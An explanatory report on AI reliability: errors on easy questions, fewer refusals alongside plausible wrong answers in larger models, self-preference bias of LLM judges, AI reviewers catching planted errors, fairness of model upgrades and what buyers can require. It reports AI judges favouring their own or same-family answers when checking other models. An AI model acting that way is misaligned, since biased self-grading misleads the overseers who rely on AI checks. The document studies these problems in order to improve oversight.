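People might try to avoid a model's errors by using it only for easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether that works. They gave 32 models, up to GPT-4, tasks such as addition, anagrams, science questions and reformatting information, and estimated how hard people would find each task.

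Models did worse on harder questions, so difficulty helps predict errors. But in most tasks, they made some errors even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 was an exception on easy science questions, where it was close to perfect. Its improvement over GPT-3.5-turbo was mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Later models were also less likely to decline to answer and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, so users had fewer warnings that a model couldn't answer a question.

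In a second experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were right. The only tasks on which they rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist might catch more errors.

It is unclear how well these results apply to current models. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, as leading models now do. A later document by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gives dozens of examples of similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but examples don't show how common the failures are. Vendrow and colleagues found that almost every leading model they tested in 2025 made mistakes on almost every simple benchmark, even after they removed faulty questions. Some strong models still failed easy questions in 2026, including the car-wash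 questions. Zhou and colleagues also studied how often people overlook errors, but apparently no one has repeated that part of the study with 2026 models.

### Using AI to check AI

A second AI model doesn't get bored, but it may share the first one's errors, which inflates grades and weakens votes. It may also favour its own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether stronger models do this less. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers. Each of the 20 then compared its own answers with others that had received nearly the same score. The researchers calculated

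self-preference = how often a model chooses its own answer − how often it chooses a given answer when neither is its own

Each comparison ran twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 0.31, choosing its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed little preference.

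Yang and colleagues report that capability was often unrelated to bias, and that more capable models were sometimes more biased. Newer versions are not necessarily fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias score of 0.23, compared with 0.02 for an earlier DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost 0, but only because its choice nearly always changed when the order of the options changed.

These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly judging which answers are equally good. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, so some answers they rated as equal may not be, and a model that correctly rates its own answer higher could look biased. Having models compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced their bias towards their own answers by 31.5% on average.

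*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, found that every model it tested preferred its own answers, ranking them higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names did not help, since the bias was about 8% smaller when judges could see them. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own, so a company that checks one model with another from the same family may not avoid the problem.

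Different AI checkers can still catch more errors together than alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and all the reviewers together caught 93, though Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up as reviewers are added. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) also finds that AI judges of clinical notes are especially likely to miss omissions. It cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but caught only a quarter to a third of either kind. People can therefore help catch omissions, but not reliably.

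### Can a lower total justify a higher rate for one group?

Upgrading from the old model to B prevents 1,600 errors outside the weak spot and adds 100 inside it. If the weak spot is a topic that makes up a tenth of each user's questions, the error rate falls from 20% to 5% for every user. If the weak spot is a group of people, the error rate rises from 20% to 30% for its members and falls for everyone else.

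One argument for the upgrade is that an error matters equally whoever suffers it, so keeping the old model would impose 1,600 errors on some people to spare others 100. B would be worse overall only if an error in the weak spot did more than 16 times as much harm as one elsewhere. People who didn't know which group they would belong to would also have reason to choose B, since it gives them a lower expected error rate. Equality can't be the only standard, because it would favour the old model even over A, which is better for both groups.

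The case against B is that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. People in the weak spot know which group they're in, and they have good reason to refuse B. Many systems may also work worst for the same group, as all nine speech recognition programs did for Black speakers, so the harms can add up. Errors also vary in seriousness. A false match in a police search is much worse than a missed match at a passport gate.

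But the company may be able to use both models. If it uses the old model in the weak spot and B everywhere else, the total falls to 400 errors and no group is worse off than before. If people also check the weak spot, the total can fall further. The lower total therefore justifies using B outside the weak spot, but not using it unchecked inside the weak spot when there is an affordable alternative.

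Using both models may not be possible. The developer may have withdrawn the old one, or the company may be unable to tell who belongs to the group without asking for information that people would rather keep private. Then the two cases conflict, and the answer depends on how serious the errors are and how much worse off the group would be. Even with both models in use, the group still has an error rate of 20%, against 2.2% for everyone else, which gives the developer a reason to improve the model for them, for instance with better training data.

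### What buyers and regulators can require

Buyers can ask for the error rate and number of questions in each slice, and who chose the slices. The number of questions matters because two errors in 40 questions give a measured rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. Regulators can require developers to publish these figures, or they can test the models themselves, as NIST does for face recognition.

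Buyers should also ask how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

A contract can require people to review a model's answers on the kinds of cases where it is known to be weak, as well as a random sample of the rest. The reviewers need enough time, and the buyer needs to know whether they are catching errors. One way to tell is to plant known errors, as Litvak did. The buyer can also pay reviewers for the planted errors they catch, so they still have a reason to check as the model improves.

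Individual users shouldn't be responsible for noticing a new weakness. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than doctors to monitor how an AI performs on different groups. A doctor who sees ten cases in the weak spot would expect two errors from the old model and three from B, a difference too small to notice. A hospital that pools 400 such cases would expect 80 and 120, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

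Before an upgrade, buyers can require notice and a slice-by-slice comparison of the two versions. They can also ask to keep the old version for any slice that gets worse until the developer fixes the problem. If they upgrade anyway, they should tell users which kinds of question the new version gets wrong more often, especially where users had learned to trust the old version.
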